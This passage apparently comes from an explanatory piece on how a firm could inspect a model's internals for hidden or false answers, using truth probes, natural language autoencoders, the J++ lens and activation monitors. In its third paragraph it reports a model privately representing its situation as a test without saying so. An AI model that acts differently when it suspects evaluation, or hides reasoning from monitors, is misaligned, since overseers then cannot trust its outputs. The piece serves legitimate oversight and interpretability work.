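A firm that rents a closed model can repeat questions, vary their framing, add earlier exchanges and ask the model to judge statements. Some services also let the firm write the start of the model's reply. To have the model continue a plain document, the firm usually needs to run it on its own machines or use a host that accepts raw text. Ablation, steering and the training in Casademunt and colleagues' study all require access to the weights.

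With the weights, the firm can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Casademunt and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of identical sentences, one preceded by an instruction to be accurate and the other by an instruction to be inaccurate. Although the training data included none of the censored topics, the probe flagged 86% of Qwen3-32B's false replies and 69% of the smaller model's. It also flagged 43% of Qwen3-32B's true replies and 3% of the smaller model's. Running a probe on thousands of briefings takes little compute, but the firm would first have to check its error rates on the particular model.

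Newer tools produce results that a person can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool helped Anthropic find cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so a fluent description may still be wrong. Anthropic has released trained versions for popular open models.

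Another tool, the J++ lens, lists concepts that are active partway through a model's processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, though they present this as preliminary. They have published the code and an online demonstration. If the family's name kept appearing in the list while a model wrote about the port's "private operator", the firm would have good reason to investigate. The firm would still need the comparison ports, because a question about ownership might activate the family's name even if the model hasn't learned that the family owns anything.

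These tools may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on methods that can help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal activity. Lindsey argues that improving, testing and deploying these monitors has become more urgent because a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less over time. With a closed model such as Claude, only the developer can use these tools, so a firm deploying it would have to ask Anthropic to look.
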